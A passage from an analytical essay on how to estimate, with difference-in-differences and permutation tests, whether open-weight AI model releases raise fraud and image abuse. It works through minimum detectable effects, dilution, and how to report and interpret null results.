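One solution is to check whether the exposed group changed by more than the comparison groups did over the same period. As with placebo dates, the p-value cannot be below one divided by the total number of groups, so Alvarez and colleagues advise using at least 20 comparison groups for a 5% test. The R1 design has about a dozen types of fraud. If only one were exposed, the lowest possible p-value would be about 1/12, or 8.3%.

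Using exposure scores avoids this limit, because the analyst can shuffle the scores among the 12 types of fraud thousands of times and see how often a random arrangement gives as large an estimate. But shuffling assumes that every type was equally likely to have a given change. Counts of rare types vary more in percentage terms, so if the exposed types are also the rare ones, the test will give too many false alarms. Alvarez and colleagues describe a correction that estimates how variability depends on a group's size and rescales the changes accordingly.

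These methods still rely on a single release. Anything else that raised text-based fraud in January 2025 would affect the same types of fraud as R1, and the shuffling test would give an equally significant result. Repeating the study for more releases helps, but slowly. If harm were equally likely to rise or fall after each release, the chance of it rising after all three of Llama 3.1 405B, R1 and K3 would be 1 in 8. For five releases, the chance would be 1 in 32, assuming they were far enough apart to count as separate trials.

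### The smallest effect a study could find

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would probably find, where "probably" usually means 80% of the time. Take one exposed series and one comparison series, each with m incidents a month, for 12 months before the release and 12 after. For a 5% test,

**minimum detectable rise = exp(2.8 × √(4φ / 12m)) − 1**

The square root is the standard error of the estimated effect on a log scale. It contains a 4 because the estimate combines four totals (two series, before and after), each of about 12m incidents. φ is the variance of the monthly counts divided by their average, and equals 1 if incidents happen independently (Poisson counts). The 2.8 is 1.96, the number of standard errors an estimate needs to be significant at 5%, plus 0.84, which raises the chance of detecting a real effect to 80%.

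If incident counts are Poisson with a mean of 100 a month, the standard error is √(4/1,200), or 0.058. The minimum detectable rise is then exp(0.162) − 1, or about 18%.

| Incidents a month in each series | Variance of the counts | Minimum detectable rise, independent months | If half of each month's deviation carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Poisson | 18% | 29% |
| 100 | Four times larger | 38% | 67% |
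| 5 | Poisson | 106% | 214% |

The last column assumes that the analyst uses correct standard errors. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) also found, in simulations, that power falls steeply as more of one period's deviation carries over into the next. At five incidents a month, which might be realistic for a narrow category of image abuse in one country, fraud or abuse would have to double before even the most favourable design could detect the increase.

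### Dilution

Most fraud does not involve open-weight models, so even a large change in their use can have a small effect on the total. Suppose 10% of fraud incidents involve AI and a quarter of those, or 2.5% of the total, involve open-weight models. If a release doubles their use and every additional case is a crime that would not otherwise have happened, the total rises by 2.5%. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 100 a month, a study would have about a 7% chance of a significant result, only slightly above the 5% chance it would have if the release had no effect.

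Counting only the relevant cases makes the effect larger but leaves fewer cases. In the table below, the comparison series always has 100 incidents a month and the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

| What the analyst counts | Incidents a month before | Rise if open-weight use doubles | Minimum detectable rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 100 | 2.5% | 18% |
| Incidents involving AI | 10 | 25% | 46% |
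| Incidents involving open weights | 2.5 | 100% | 108% |

The last row comes close, but it requires investigators to trace every case to an open-weight model, which they can rarely do. The middle row depends on the AI label, and a change in labelling could easily produce a 25% rise.

Larger datasets would reduce the random variation. Detecting a 2.5% rise in all incidents would take about 4,300 incidents a month in each series if the counts are Poisson, or about 17,000 if their variance is four times as large. A large national fraud database might have that many. But if the two series drifted apart by only 0.2% a month, that would produce a false effect of the same size. Collecting more reports wouldn't fix this, so with enough data the study is limited by whether the parallel trends assumption holds.

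### Reporting a null

"No significant effect" is an incomplete result, because it could come from a precise study of a harmless release or an imprecise study of a harmful one. A useful report gives the interval and names the effects that it excludes. For 100 Poisson incidents a month, it might read:

> Exposed fraud rose by 3% relative to comparison fraud in the 12 months after the release (95% interval −8% to +15%). The data are hard to reconcile with a rise of 20% or more, but they are consistent with both a 5% rise and no change.

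If the counts had four times the variance, the same estimate of 3% would have an interval of −18% to +29%, which would no longer rule out a 20% rise. The report should also give the breakdown value for the upper limit, which is how far parallel trends could fail before a 20% rise became plausible.

The analyst should then compare the interval with the smallest effect that would change a decision, which should be chosen before the study. The interval in the example reaches 15%. If a government would delay the next release only for a rise of 20% or more, the result is informative. If a 10% rise would be enough, the result is inconclusive. In a country with a million fraud reports a year, even a 2.5% rise would mean 25,000 more.

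The upper limit is also easier to interpret as a change in the crimes that the model could affect. Say open-weight models were involved in 2.5 of every 100 incidents before the release. If the total then rose by 15% and all the additional incidents involved open-weight models, the 2.5 would become 17.5. The null result is therefore compatible with a sevenfold increase in fraud involving open-weight models.

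### Whether a bounded null is still useful

A supporter of open release could reply that this standard is too demanding. Fraud, malware and image abuse are the harms that most people would suffer, and some critics predict large increases in them. If careful studies rule out those increases, the public debate should change, even if nobody can rule out a rise of 2.5%.

A null finding counts much more against a large effect than a small one. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a release raised fraud by 18% and a 70% chance that it did nothing. If a study with 80% power to detect an 18% rise finds no significant effect, the regulator should lower the 30% to about 8%. Such a study would find no significant effect 20% of the time if the release had raised fraud by 18%, and 95% of the time if it had done nothing. If the suspected rise were only 2.5%, the same finding would leave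 the probability just under 30%.

A null finding is also informative only about the harms the study counted. A study that finds no rise in ordinary fraud provides little evidence about sexual images of real people, where open weights may matter more. This method cannot measure effects on rare mass-casualty events.

Small effects can also accumulate across releases. If ten successive releases each raised fraud by 2.5%, ten studies, one per release, would probably all report nulls, and fraud would end up 28% higher. Each study might be accurate about its own release, but a policymaker deciding whether to restrict open-weight models in general would be wrong to read the ten nulls as evidence that these models do no harm.
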